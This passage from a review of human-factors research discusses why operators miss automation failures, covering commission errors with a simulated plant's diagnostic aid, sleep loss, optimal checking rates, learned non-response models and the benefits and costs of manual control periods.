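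In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made every necessary check. They ordered the wrong repair even though the information they needed to reject the diagnosis had appeared on their screens. These 11 students were not complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because their checking met the researchers' standard. The students who erred did not have significantly lower verification scores than those who caught the mistake, perhaps because almost everyone in this experiment checked thoroughly.

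An operator who has seen readings that contradict the aid might knowingly discount them, judging the aid more likely to be right than the instruments. Or the operator might open the readings without taking them in, like a driver who looks in a mirror and doesn't notice the car in it.

The time students spent on each reading suggests that most of the 11 had not taken the readings in. While the aid was right, students who later erred and students who later caught the mistake spent about the same time per reading. When the aid was wrong, those who caught it slowed down, while those who erred kept to their usual speed. This doesn't explain why only some students noticed the contradiction, since they may have slowed down because they had already noticed it. But the unchanged speed of those who erred is evidence against discounting, because a student who saw the contradiction and weighed it up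 would probably have slowed down too.

To test this directly in the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, 6 had not made all the necessary checks. The other 5 had, but only 1 could correctly report what the readings showed. He had knowingly discounted them and could give no clear reason. Three of the remaining 4 said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower, and the other could not recall how two critical readings compared.

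Manzey and colleagues conclude that these four students looked at the readings without taking them in. They think it unlikely that the students misread the data to fit the diagnosis, because the readings unambiguously contradicted it and the students were well trained. But the aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow. The three students may never have registered the true value, or may have misremembered it because they had accepted the diagnosis. Questions asked after the decision cannot show which happened. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, but students who notice a contradiction have more reason to remember the readings.

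### Students who had been awake for 20 hours

The Berlin researchers tested whether tired operators rely more heavily on an aid. Each of 32 students ran the plant once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses before making its only mistake at the end of the second session, which was at night for half the students and during the day for the other half.

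Seven of 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis during the day, compared with 1 of 16 at night, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (exact p-value about 0.04). At night, students also made 97 per cent of the necessary checks, up from 92 per cent during the day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. The extra care required more effort, by their own report, and slowed their responses on a side task. The students knew that they were tired and that researchers were recording their performance, so a night-shift operator months into the job might not make the same effort.

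The daytime errors seem to have come from incomplete checking. For the misdiagnosed fault, the seven students who missed the mistake made 61.5 per cent of the necessary checks on average, while the nine who caught it made all of them. The seven had also been checking less and less as the sessions went on.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues found part of the same pattern in people who had not stayed up. They tested 49 people on AutoCAMS at either 5 in the morning or 5 in the afternoon. The morning group opened more readings before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. When that diagnosis came, they took more steps to confirm it than they had for correct ones. The afternoon group treated the wrong diagnosis like a correct one. But the morning group's repairs were not measurably more accurate, so the extra checking did not clearly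 prevent errors.

### An aid that is wrong and an aid that is gone

A diagnostic aid can also stop working, leaving the operator with an alarm but no diagnosis. In their 2015 experiment, Wickens and colleagues tested this failure and a wrong diagnosis on separate groups, so each was the first failure participants experienced. Both failures made participants slower and less accurate at diagnosing the fault, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

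Clegg and colleagues made a similar comparison, measuring accuracy as the share of repair orders that were correct. It averaged 0.89 when the aid was right, 0.17 when it was wrong and 0.66 when it was gone. The plant also stayed outside its safe range for an average of 177 seconds after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 130 when the aid was gone and 85 when it was right. Everyone received a wrong diagnosis before the aid disappeared, so by then they had more practice and knew that the aid could fail. The gap between 0.17 and 0.66 therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of failure, although Wickens and colleagues also found a difference using separate groups.

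The average accuracy of 0.17 means that at most about one person in six ordered the right repair and no wrong one. It does not mean that 83 per cent of people made commission errors, because someone who followed the aid and then found the right repair would score 0.5, and someone who rejected the aid but ordered a different wrong repair would score zero.

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment also shows that a wrong diagnosis can be much worse than no diagnosis. Soon after 43 per cent of the aided students had accepted a wrong diagnosis, the researchers removed the aid for the last block. The students then diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using the aid, and faster. Most of those who had accepted the wrong diagnosis therefore probably knew how to diagnose faults by hand. A diagnosis on the screen, even a wrong one, lets a student choose a repair without first working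 out what the readings mean, which a student without an aid has to do.

After losing the aid, however, students who had used the most automated version were slightly worse than before at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand, while students who had used the other versions had improved. The most automated version had controlled the oxygen level for them, so they had missed the practice.

In an earlier experiment, Lorenz et al. (2002) gave operators of a similar simulated system one of three aids. The first was a computerised fault-finding guide, the second gave a diagnosis and recommended a recovery, and the third also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. Support failed completely in 10 per cent of trials. When it did, operators who had been using the second aid slowed down more than those who had been using the third. Lorenz et al. attribute this to the time that automatic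 recovery had freed up, which operators used to study the fault.

Manzey and colleagues are cautious about this explanation. The most automated aid in the 2002 experiment always waited a fixed time for a veto, so operators could check its diagnosis without delaying the repair. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the aid acted as soon as the student confirmed, and students with the most automated version confirmed fastest. Spare time may lead operators to check more only if they can't use it to finish sooner. Practice effects in the 2002 experiment also make its results hard to interpret.

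### Why the rates range from under 5 to 74 per cent

The table lists the commission error rates from the Berlin experiments, with exact binomial intervals. It includes an earlier experiment on training with wrong diagnoses, for which Manzey and colleagues give a rate of 21 per cent, which is 5 of the 24 students.

| Experiment | Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Followed the wrong diagnosis | 95% interval |
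|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | No, but silent failures | 17 of 23 (74%) | 52–90% |
| Sleep loss, day | No | 7 of 16 (44%) | 20–70% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | No | 18 of 42 (43%) | 28–59% |
| Earlier training experiment | Some students, in training | 5 of 24 (21%) | 7–42% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, first wrong diagnosis | No | 9 of 44 (20%) | 10–35% |
| Sleep loss, night | No | 1 of 16 (6%) | 0–30% |
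| Reichenbach and colleagues, second wrong diagnosis | Yes | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 1–15% |

Small samples account for some of the spread. The rates of 44, 43 and 20 per cent, all from rested students given their first wrong diagnosis, are just about consistent with a single true rate of around a third, but the 74 per cent rate is not.

Experience of a wrong diagnosis seems to explain the lowest rate, but experience of other failures does not protect operators in the same way. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had met silent failures (unreported faults) in training made about as many commission errors as the rest. Students who missed a silent failure were also no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. How often an operator misses silent failures is therefore a poor guide to how often they will accept a wrong diagnosis.

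Training may explain part of the difference between 74 and 20 per cent. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute practical test of diagnosing faults by hand, whereas Bahner and colleagues report no such test. Clegg and colleagues' participants, who did very badly with the wrong diagnosis, had learned the plant from a slide presentation of 30 to 40 minutes and one short practice block. But good training evidently does not guarantee a low rate, because the students in the sleep-loss experiment had also passed a practical test, and 44 per cent of those tested during the day still followed the aid.

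The difficulty of the fault is harder to assess, because only Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had a manual group for comparison. If Bahner and colleagues happened to choose a fault that students often misdiagnose without the aid, the aid would account for only part of the 74 per cent. The contradiction may also have been easier to see in some experiments than in others. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, a nitrogen flow far below normal showed that the diagnosis was wrong. More people would probably accept a wrong diagnosis that only a control intervention can expose.

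For these rates, each student received only one wrong diagnosis from the aid, and everyone in an experiment received the same one or a close equivalent. The intervals account for chance differences between students but not for the choice of fault, and testing more students on the same fault would not change that. Researchers would need to have the aid misdiagnose several faults and also give each fault to a manual group.

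## Why do operators stop checking, and is it a mistake?

Some of the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped readings, and others had opened the right readings without taking them in. The leading explanation of missed automation failures also concerns attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for the operator's attention. In the gauge experiments, a participant who wants to do well overall will look mostly at the target, because it will drift away within seconds if they don't.

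Trust also affects where operators look. A participant who believes the computer will handle the gauges has less reason to look at them, and so notices fewer failures. This makes the computer seem more reliable than it is. Manzey and colleagues expected trust and checking to develop through feedback loops like this one, driven by the operator's own experience with an aid.

Incident reports from real flights suggest that pilots fail to monitor automation more often because of competing work than because of excessive trust. Jones and Endsley analysed 143 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System from 1986 to 1992 and looked at the reasons for such failures. According to Gawron's summary, the most frequent reason was distraction by another task, and over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent one. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines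 jet near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. The reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may find it easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted a machine too much.

### Where people look

Eye movements provide a more direct test of the attention account. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where air traffic controllers looked while an automated aid helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar. The attention account predicts this, but a controller who has spotted a conflict also has a reason to keep looking at it, so only looks before that moment are good evidence. Slides from a 2021 presentation, published by the National Academies, describe a more general pattern in which people look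 less at the process being controlled as automation does more of the task.

Two experiments suggest that people don't miss failures just because their eyes are elsewhere. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that participants still monitored poorly when reliability was constant at 87.5 per cent, but not when it varied. Also in 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task itself, so that anyone following the target was also looking at the gauges, but this did not remove the effect either.

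Where people look therefore can't be the whole explanation. A participant can follow the target through a set of gauges without registering that one of the pointers is off centre, much as some of the Berlin students opened a reading and did not take it in. An eye tracker would record both as checks, so it can overestimate how much a person checks. Clutter may also explain Duley and colleagues' result, since a pointer may be harder to notice with a moving target behind it. But clutter would presumably affect people equally under constant and variable reliability, so it can't easily explain a difference between the two conditions.

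### Does trust predict misses?

Trust in the automation may not be the main cause of misses. Bailey and Scerbo found some evidence that people who trusted it more missed more failures, but other results suggest that the link is weak. The Berlin students' trust recovered after they caught the aid in a mistake, but they kept checking thoroughly. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic simulation, higher trust than usual went with better handling of the conflicts that the automation missed.

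People with similar levels of trust can also rely on automation to different degrees. In *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on decision aids, older and younger adults gave similar trust ratings but relied on the automation differently, which the thesis attributes to differences in how heavy they found the workload. In Riley's experiments, people could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. According to Gawron, the proportion of students using the automation did not fall after it failed, and in a follow-up a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure. The experiments measured use of the automation, not missed failures, but they show that even an obvious failure may not change behaviour much.

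Researchers have also tried to predict misses from people's general attitude to machines, using the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed it with 139 undergraduates. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, separated general attitudes to automation from confidence, reliance, trust and safety-related complacency. Another 175 undergraduates gave similar results. This consistency alone does not show that the scale predicts how people monitor a gauge.

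Scores on the complacency-potential scale predict monitoring only modestly. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* compared the monitoring of 24 non-pilots with their scores on the scale and on a personality inventory. Higher complacency potential went with poorer detection in only one subgroup, where the correlation was −0.42, so the scale accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in detection. If the subgroup was half of the participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to +0.20. Testing several measures in several subgroups also makes a chance correlation more likely.

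People's confidence in themselves may matter as well as their confidence in the machine. Prinzel studied self-efficacy, here meaning people's belief in their own ability to monitor, and called it a "double-edged" sword. Higher self-efficacy reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people managed their workload and increased other hazardous states of awareness. Someone who insists on checking everything, for example, may become overloaded.

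### How often would an optimal observer look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a miss is evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than an optimal observer would have. Even an optimal observer misses some failures, because looking at one display means not looking at another. This challenges the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that people who miss failures are checking too little. Moray (2003) called operators complacent if they check less often than is optimal, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic" if they check at the optimal rate.

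Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters in the gauge task. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges every $T$ seconds and a failure begins at a random moment between two glances. The participant catches it if the next glance comes within the ten-second window. When $T$ is longer than 10 seconds, the chance of catching the failure is

$$P=\frac{10}{T}.$$

In 1993, operators detected an average of 33 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, which corresponds to one glance every 30 seconds, or 20 in a ten-minute block. When reliability varied, they detected 82 per cent, which corresponds to one glance about every 12 seconds, or 49 in a block.

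To be certain of catching every failure, the participant would have to look every 10 seconds, or 60 times per block. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the participant would catch two failures in those 60 glances. In an experiment with one failure in half an hour, the participant would need 180 glances to be certain of catching it, and would see nothing wrong in nearly all of them. For a system that fails once in 10 million hours, an operator with the same 10-second window would need about 3.6 billion glances per failure.

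These figures are correct only if the participant takes in all four gauges at each glance, recognises a failure immediately and still has time to press the key. A participant who goes by the pointers alone has only about six seconds. The figures also require glances at exact intervals, but whether people look at a dial depends partly on where its pointer is and how fast it is moving. If glances came at completely random times, averaging one every $T$ seconds, the chance of catching a failure would be $1-e^{-10/T}$. The table gives the time between glances that would produce each detection rate.

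| Detection rate | Regular glances, 10-second window | Regular glances, 6-second window | Random glances, 10-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 30 seconds | 18 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 82% | 12 seconds | 7 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100% | 10 seconds | 6 seconds | Impossible |

On any of these assumptions, a participant could miss two-thirds of the failures while still checking the gauges two or three times a minute. Few people would call that neglect in someone who was also steering and pumping fuel. The calculation assumes that participants noticed every failure they looked at. If they sometimes looked at one without noticing it, they must have checked even more often.

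### Was it worth looking more often?

Whether one glance every 30 seconds is too few depends on how much a glance disrupts the operator's other tasks and how much catching a failure matters. As long as glances are at least 10 seconds apart, each has the same chance of finding a failure. That chance is 2 in 60 when the automation is 87.5 per cent reliable and 7 in 60 when it is 56.25 per cent reliable.

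If every glance is also equally burdensome, a participant who values a caught failure at more than 30 glances should look every 10 seconds, and one who values it at fewer should not look at all. The best rate would then be the same at both levels of reliability for anyone who valued a catch highly enough.

Bagheri and Jamieson reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of the multitask simulation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned a penalty to different ways of dividing attention and found that the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, apparently their own replication of the gauge study. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but improved over time. Bagheri and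 Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should have made monitoring worse as participants got used to the automation.

Their model provides the standard that Moray and Inagaki called for, but its results depend on the costs entered into it. The constant-high participants fell short of the optimum, so the model does not show that they checked adequately. It is mainly evidence against the idea that operators gradually become complacent.

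Each additional glance at the gauges probably disrupts the steering more than the last. A quick look every 30 seconds hardly affects it, but looking away every few seconds may let the target escape. If so, the best rate is somewhere between never and every 10 seconds, and it should be higher when failures are more common. Constant-low participants, whose automation failed more often, should therefore look more often and catch a larger share of failures than constant-high participants. They did in Bagheri and Jamieson's replication but not in the 1993 experiment.

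The instructions are the best guide to how much participants thought catching a failure was worth. They gave priority to steering and fuel but did not specify how much worse steering could get in exchange for catching one more failure. A participant who looked at the gauges twice a minute could reasonably claim to have followed the instructions.

The variable group's results are the strongest evidence against this defence. Its members had the same instructions and caught far more failures, without doing significantly worse at steering or fuel management. If they managed this by looking about 29 more times per block, the extra glances seem to have had very little effect on their other tasks. At 87.5 per cent reliability, those glances would have let an operator catch about one more failure every ten minutes. The constant group could apparently have done the same, so it probably checked less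 than was optimal.

The participants could choose the best rate of checking only if they knew how often the computer failed. Someone who catches a third of the failures and never hears about the rest will think the computer fails much less often than it does. Given that belief, checking rarely may be sensible rather than careless, even though it is a mistake given the true failure rate.

Participants may also be unable to check much more when asked. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* varied the instructions for a simulated process plant to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. The groups showed few differences when the diagnostic aid first failed. Either the instructions were too weak to make participants more attentive, or being more attentive did not help much. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*,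 Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. If so, a fair standard for people would allow some lapses, unlike that of an "optimal" observer who never misses a scheduled glance.

### Checking against a list

The plant experiments offer another way to answer Moray and Inagaki. The Berlin researchers' verification score compares a student's checks with a list of necessary ones. The researchers had told the students to check the aid's diagnoses, so a student who skipped a necessary check had done less than instructed, regardless of how often the aid failed or how much time or effort a click took.

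This makes the evidence for complacency much stronger than a count of misses. But a reading needed for certainty is not always worth taking. Suppose an aid has been right 20 times in a row, three of the four necessary readings agree with it, and taking the fourth would delay an urgent repair. Skipping the fourth might be a good decision, even though the student would score only 0.75. Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer would weigh the delay against the chance of a wrong repair, but the verification score ignores this trade-off. The instructions set the standard for checking in a training experiment, but an operator on a real plant may have good reasons to use a less demanding one.

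The same method is harder to apply to failures that produce no alarm, because there is no diagnosis to determine which readings the operator should check and when. The researcher has to decide how often operators should check a plant that is working normally, which requires assumptions about how common faults are and how quickly they cause harm.

### Tiredness, rare signals and too little work

Operators may miss automation failures partly because people would miss any signal that rare, whether or not automation was involved. In laboratory experiments on vigilance, signals typically make up only 2 to 5 per cent of events (Grier, 2003). If each glance at the gauges counts as an event, about 3 per cent of glances in the constant-high condition would find a failure, which is within this range. The figure is about 12 per cent in the constant-low condition and 0.6 per cent in an experiment with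 one failure in half an hour.

Grier attributes the decline in vigilance over time to the drain of watching on mental resources, not to boredom or low arousal. If so, steering and pumping fuel as well would use up those resources faster. This could explain why, in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people with all three tasks missed more late failures, while people with only the gauges showed no decline.

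In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton suggest a quite different explanation, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. Someone with too little to do would then have less attention available when the automation fails. They also complained that the theory of how people work with automation was still unclear, with explanations ranging from effort and trust to vigilance and mental workload.

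Underload could explain why Skitka's aided participants steered no better than the others, even though the aid did some of their work. It does not fit the gauge experiments, where people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. If underload were the cause, they should have done worst. Underload may still matter over a long shift, which a two-hour experiment cannot show.

In the 1993 study, the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups worked for the same length of time and had the same number of failures on average, so neither tiredness nor the rarity of failures easily explains the difference between them. Rarity fits the results of the Toronto replication better.

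### Learning not to respond

Farrell and Lewandowsky proposed that operators learn not to respond. Their article, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), presents a computer model built on a network that learns associations from experience. Each time a pointer drifts and the automation corrects it, the operator sees a malfunction and does nothing. This strengthens the association between malfunctions and doing nothing, which eventually carries over to malfunctions that the automation does not handle.

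A rule much simpler than their network illustrates the idea. Let $v$ be the strength of the operator's tendency to respond to an off-centre pointer. After each malfunction, $v$ moves a small step towards 1 if the operator responded and towards 0 if not:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\alpha(o-v),$$

where $o$ is 1 for a response and 0 for no response, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the operator caught every failure, $v$ would settle around 0.125 at 87.5 per cent reliability and around 0.44 at 56.25 per cent. When the operator misses a failure, $o$ is 0 and the tendency weakens further. Misses therefore lead to more misses, unless something else, such as the instruction to supervise the automation, keeps the operator responding.

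This simple rule predicts that people will do best under constant low reliability, worse under variable reliability and worst under constant high reliability. This prediction is closer to the Toronto results than to the 1993 results. Farrell and Lewandowsky report that their model does reproduce the effect of variable reliability, so it must do more than track average reliability. It also reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator. Reproducing known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones, because a modeller can adjust a model until it fits.

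Learned non-response could occur even when the operator is looking straight at the gauge, so it could have occurred with Duley and colleagues' overlaid display. Eye tracking alone could not confirm it, because a person who looks at the pointer may not register its position. An experimenter could stop the task just after a participant looks at the pointer without responding and ask where it was, as the Berlin researchers did with their plant readings. If the participant knew that the pointer was off centre but had not pressed the key, that would be good evidence for learned non-response.

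Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Humans Learn About the Reliability of Automation?*, fitted several models to people's judgements of an automated adviser in a maritime classification task. In the best model, people learned from the gap between what they expected and what happened, and learned faster when conditions were changeable. This suggests that variable reliability could help operators catch failures by keeping their estimates open to new evidence. The participants were judging reliability, not watching for silent failures, so the link to misses is still a conjecture.

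Other models predict where an operator will look. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) includes a computational model of complacency and an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. A model that Wickens, Sebok and colleagues published in 2015, based partly on visual scanning, predicted how people using that arm responded when the automation failed after a run of correct trials. But scanning did not account for all of complacency's effect on attention. This agrees with the results from the overlaid gauges and the Berlin students, where people also missed things that were in front of them.

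Engineers may find models of complacency useful even if psychologists never agree on what complacency is. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) class complacency, trust and vigilance as hidden states, which are difficult to define precisely or measure directly. They acknowledge that these states are controversial but consider them useful for designing and verifying systems that depend on a human operator. To predict misses from a hidden state, an engineer has to estimate that state from something other than those misses, such as a record of the operator's checks.

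## Which changes to the task reduce misses?

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, gave the automated gauge task back to the operator now and then, which reduced misses for a while. Farrell and Lewandowsky's model of learned non-response later reproduced this benefit. Other experimenters left the computer in charge of the gauges and changed the display or the training, with much less success.

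### Ten minutes back at the gauges

Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the gauges and they watched for its failures. After 40 minutes, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes, then returned the task to the computer. Participants in a second group did the same only if their detection rate had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups with a manual period detected significantly more afterwards.

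Two conference papers from a US Navy research programme, collected in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, give detection rates from what seems to be an early version of the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots in three groups. Participants detected about 35 per cent of failures in the first four ten-minute blocks. Two groups then took over the gauges for one block and did much better. In the next block, with the automation back on, these groups detected 60 per cent of failures, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the control group. The difference shrank over the remaining blocks.

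Detection of failures probably rose by about 22 percentage points on average after the manual period. The 2008 review by Singh and colleagues reports gains of 21.8 and 21.4 per cent for the two groups, whereas one of the navy papers reports "about 62%". These figures agree if the review's are percentage points and the navy paper's is a relative increase, since a rise of 21.6 points from 35 per cent is an increase of 62 per cent. Participants would then have detected about 57 per cent of failures after the manual period. In the original gauge experiment, non-pilots detected just over 75 per cent of malfunctions by hand, so ten minutes of manual work closed roughly half the gap between detection with automation and detection by hand.

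The size of the gain is uncertain. The automation was 87.5 per cent reliable, so if each block had 16 malfunctions, as in the original experiment, each participant faced only two failures per block. With six people in each group and the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the 30-point difference just after the manual period has a margin of error of about 37 points. The average over several blocks is better evidence than any single block.

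### On a schedule, or only when performance drops?

Taking over the gauges at a fixed time and taking over only after poor performance produced almost identical gains, but the experiment could hardly have shown a difference between the two methods. Participants in the second group avoided the manual period if they met a detection standard, which was 55 per cent according to the 2008 review and 57 per cent according to one of the navy papers. With eight failures in 40 minutes, either figure meant catching at least five. Someone with a true detection rate of 35 per cent would do that only about one time in ten. Nearly everyone in the second group therefore probably took over the gauges, as everyone in the first group did.

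Another experiment in Morrison let some of the poor performers refuse the manual period. Early results showed no clear advantage or disadvantage to giving them the choice.

### Pilots, other tasks and repeated manual periods

Automation reduced pilots' detection rate less than non-pilots'. Eight pilots detected about 70 per cent of malfunctions when doing the task manually and about 55 per cent of automation failures, while the non-pilots' rate fell from over 75 to about 32 per cent. A period of doing the task manually still helped pilots, who afterwards detected significantly more failures than a control group of pilots.

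A temporary return to manual control also seems to help with tasks other than the gauges. In one of the navy experiments, the computer handled steering, fuel management or the gauges for 40 minutes before and after a ten-minute manual period. The manual period improved fault detection in all three tasks, apparently most in fuel management. Detection then declined at about the same rate as it had at the start.

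Because the gain faded, the researchers tried a second manual period 20 minutes after the end of the first. Non-pilots detected significantly more failures after the manual periods than before them. In a similar study with pilots, failure detection under automation after the manual periods did not differ significantly from detection by hand. The 2008 review reports a 29 per cent gain for the pilots but does not make clear whether this means percentage points. The navy researchers thought repeated manual periods might prevent the decline indefinitely, but two periods are not enough to establish that.

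### What a manual period costs

A period of manual control can cause more misses than it prevents. In ten automated minutes, the computer leaves two malfunctions to the operator, who misses about 1.3 of them at a detection rate of 35 per cent. In ten manual minutes, the operator has to catch all 16 malfunctions, and at a detection rate of 75 per cent misses four, or 2.7 more than under automation. Over the next 40 minutes, a 22-point gain in the detection rate lets the operator catch about 1.7 more of the eight automation failures. Overall, the manual period therefore adds about one miss.

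For a manual period to avoid increasing total misses, the operator would have to catch about 81 per cent of malfunctions by hand. The eight students who provided the manual baseline in the first navy report did better than that, so a manual period could still reduce total misses with some operators. It becomes harder to justify as automation becomes more reliable, because the operator then has fewer failures to catch afterwards but just as many malfunctions to handle during the manual period. An employer could avoid the problem by using simulated malfunctions if the operator's other work could safely wait.

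Operators also steer and manage fuel less well during a manual period, when they have to work the gauges themselves. In a navy experiment with 24 non-pilots, handing the gauges to the computer for ten minutes improved performance on the other two tasks by 0.27 standard deviations, though the improvement was smaller in people who had practised more. Participants did no worse after an automated block than before it, so the experiment gave no evidence that switching does lasting harm.

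Switching too often may itself worsen performance. In another navy experiment, participants could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, the computer took over on a schedule copied from another participant. In preliminary results, participants performed worse with more switches, though the effect was smaller when they controlled the switching themselves.

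Designers could avoid switching by permanently sharing the gauge task between person and computer. When navy researchers tried this, participants reported higher workload. They had to notice that a pointer had drifted and then work out whether they or the computer should correct it.

### Moving the gauges to the centre

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges from the edge of the screen, away from the steering, to the centre. Twelve non-pilots each completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. For six of them, the automation was always 87.5 per cent reliable, and for the other six its reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent. Only the constant-reliability group monitored poorly, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had traded speed for accuracy or sacrificed one task for another.

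Placing the gauges centrally therefore does not prevent misses, but it may still reduce them. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group with the gauges in their usual place. As in the Toronto replication, the variable-reliability group may have done better than the constant-reliability group only because it faced more failures.

Parasuraman and Riley's review *Humans and Automation* (1997) lists salience among the influences on how well people monitor automation, along with workload, reliability and consistency. But making the automation's indicators more noticeable may not help with failures that the automation does not detect. In the gauge task, the green "OK" light stays on during a failure, so a brighter light would only make the false reassurance more noticeable. The highlighter in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment posed the same danger.

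A display of the computer's confidence would help only if that confidence were lower during failures. Prompting operators to look at a neglected gauge would not require the computer to detect its own failure. But Duley and colleagues' overlaid gauges did not remove the effect either, which suggests that a prompt could change where operators look without making them notice much more. A test of this would have to count misses as well as glances.

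### Practice, feedback and priorities

Training people before the automation takes over has had little effect. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman found that participants with 60 minutes of manual practice missed as many failures as those with 30. In a later experiment described in the 2008 review, participants with more manual practice reported a lower workload, but their detection rate was only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant. Metzger and colleagues (2000) trained people to shift priority between the tasks and found only a trend towards better detection.

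Singh and colleagues also report that telling participants how they had performed did not improve detection overall. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep missing failures because they never learn about their misses. However, the review describes the messages only as "successful" or "failure" feedback. If the feedback was that general, it would not have told participants which pointer had drifted or when. An alert after each missed failure, like the one in Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, would test the idea better.

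### Recent responses or renewed responsibility?

Removing the competing work clearly reduced misses, as did varying the automation's reliability and adding a manual period. A manual period gives participants many more malfunctions to correct by hand. People with variable reliability also had more to correct than people whose automation was always 87.5 per cent reliable. Moving the gauges, which did not clearly reduce misses, added no malfunctions to correct.

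Manual practice also requires many responses, since an hour at 16 malfunctions every ten minutes would contain 96. But participants practice before the automation takes over, and the benefit of a manual period was already fading within 40 minutes. Recent responses therefore seem to matter more than the total number, which fits Farrell and Lewandowsky's idea of learned non-response.

But the simple learning rule in the previous section predicts a faster decline than the experiments found. Under that rule, responding strengthens the tendency to respond at the same rate as not responding weakens it. If ten manual minutes close about half the gap, ten automated minutes should undo about half the gain. If detection rises in proportion to the tendency to respond, a gain of 25 points in the first automated block would shrink to about 12, 6 and 3 points in the next three. The average over the four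 blocks would be about 12 points, but the reported average was nearly 22. Either the rule is too simple or the manual period also helped in some other way.

Temporarily returning the gauges to manual control may have helped by giving them a higher priority. A tone and an on-screen message announced the change 30 seconds beforehand, and participants then had sole responsibility for the gauges. They may have kept paying more attention to them after the computer took over again. Detection rates cannot show whether people looked more often, noticed more when they looked, or became more willing to press the key.

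An experimenter could test whether operators miss fewer automation failures because they have recently corrected malfunctions or because they have been made responsible for the gauges again. Two groups would get the same announcement and ten minutes in sole charge of the gauges, but only one group would have malfunctions to correct, 16 in all. If only that group then missed fewer automation failures, the recent corrections would be the likely cause. If both groups improved equally, the renewed responsibility would be the more likely cause.

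## What omission probabilities do the experiments yield, and where can they be used?

The measured miss rates range from near zero to 80 per cent. The table lists them with the participants' work and the number of unreported or unhandled faults each person met. The last column gives the miss rate for similar faults without automation. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Experiment | Work | Reliability | Failures per person | People | Miss rate | Without automation |
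|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 | Gauges, steering, fuel | Constant, 87.5% or 56.25% | 20 or 70 | 12 | 67% | About 7–30% in other groups |
| Same experiment | Gauges, steering, fuel | Variable, 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 45 | 12 | 18% | About 7–30% in other groups |
| Their second experiment | Gauges only | Constant or variable | 20 or more | 16 | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
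| Navy programme, non-pilots | Gauges, steering, fuel | Constant, 87.5% | 8 | 18 | About 65% | Just under 25% |
| Navy programme, pilots | Gauges, steering, fuel | – | – | 8 | About 45% | About 30% |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996 | Gauges, steering, fuel | One failure per half-hour | 2 | – | About half | – |
| Foroughi and colleagues, 2023 | Three search feeds | Near-perfect | 1 | 73 | 66% | – |
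| Thackray and Touchstone, 1989 | Radar only | 92% | 2 | 20 | 12.5% | 10% |
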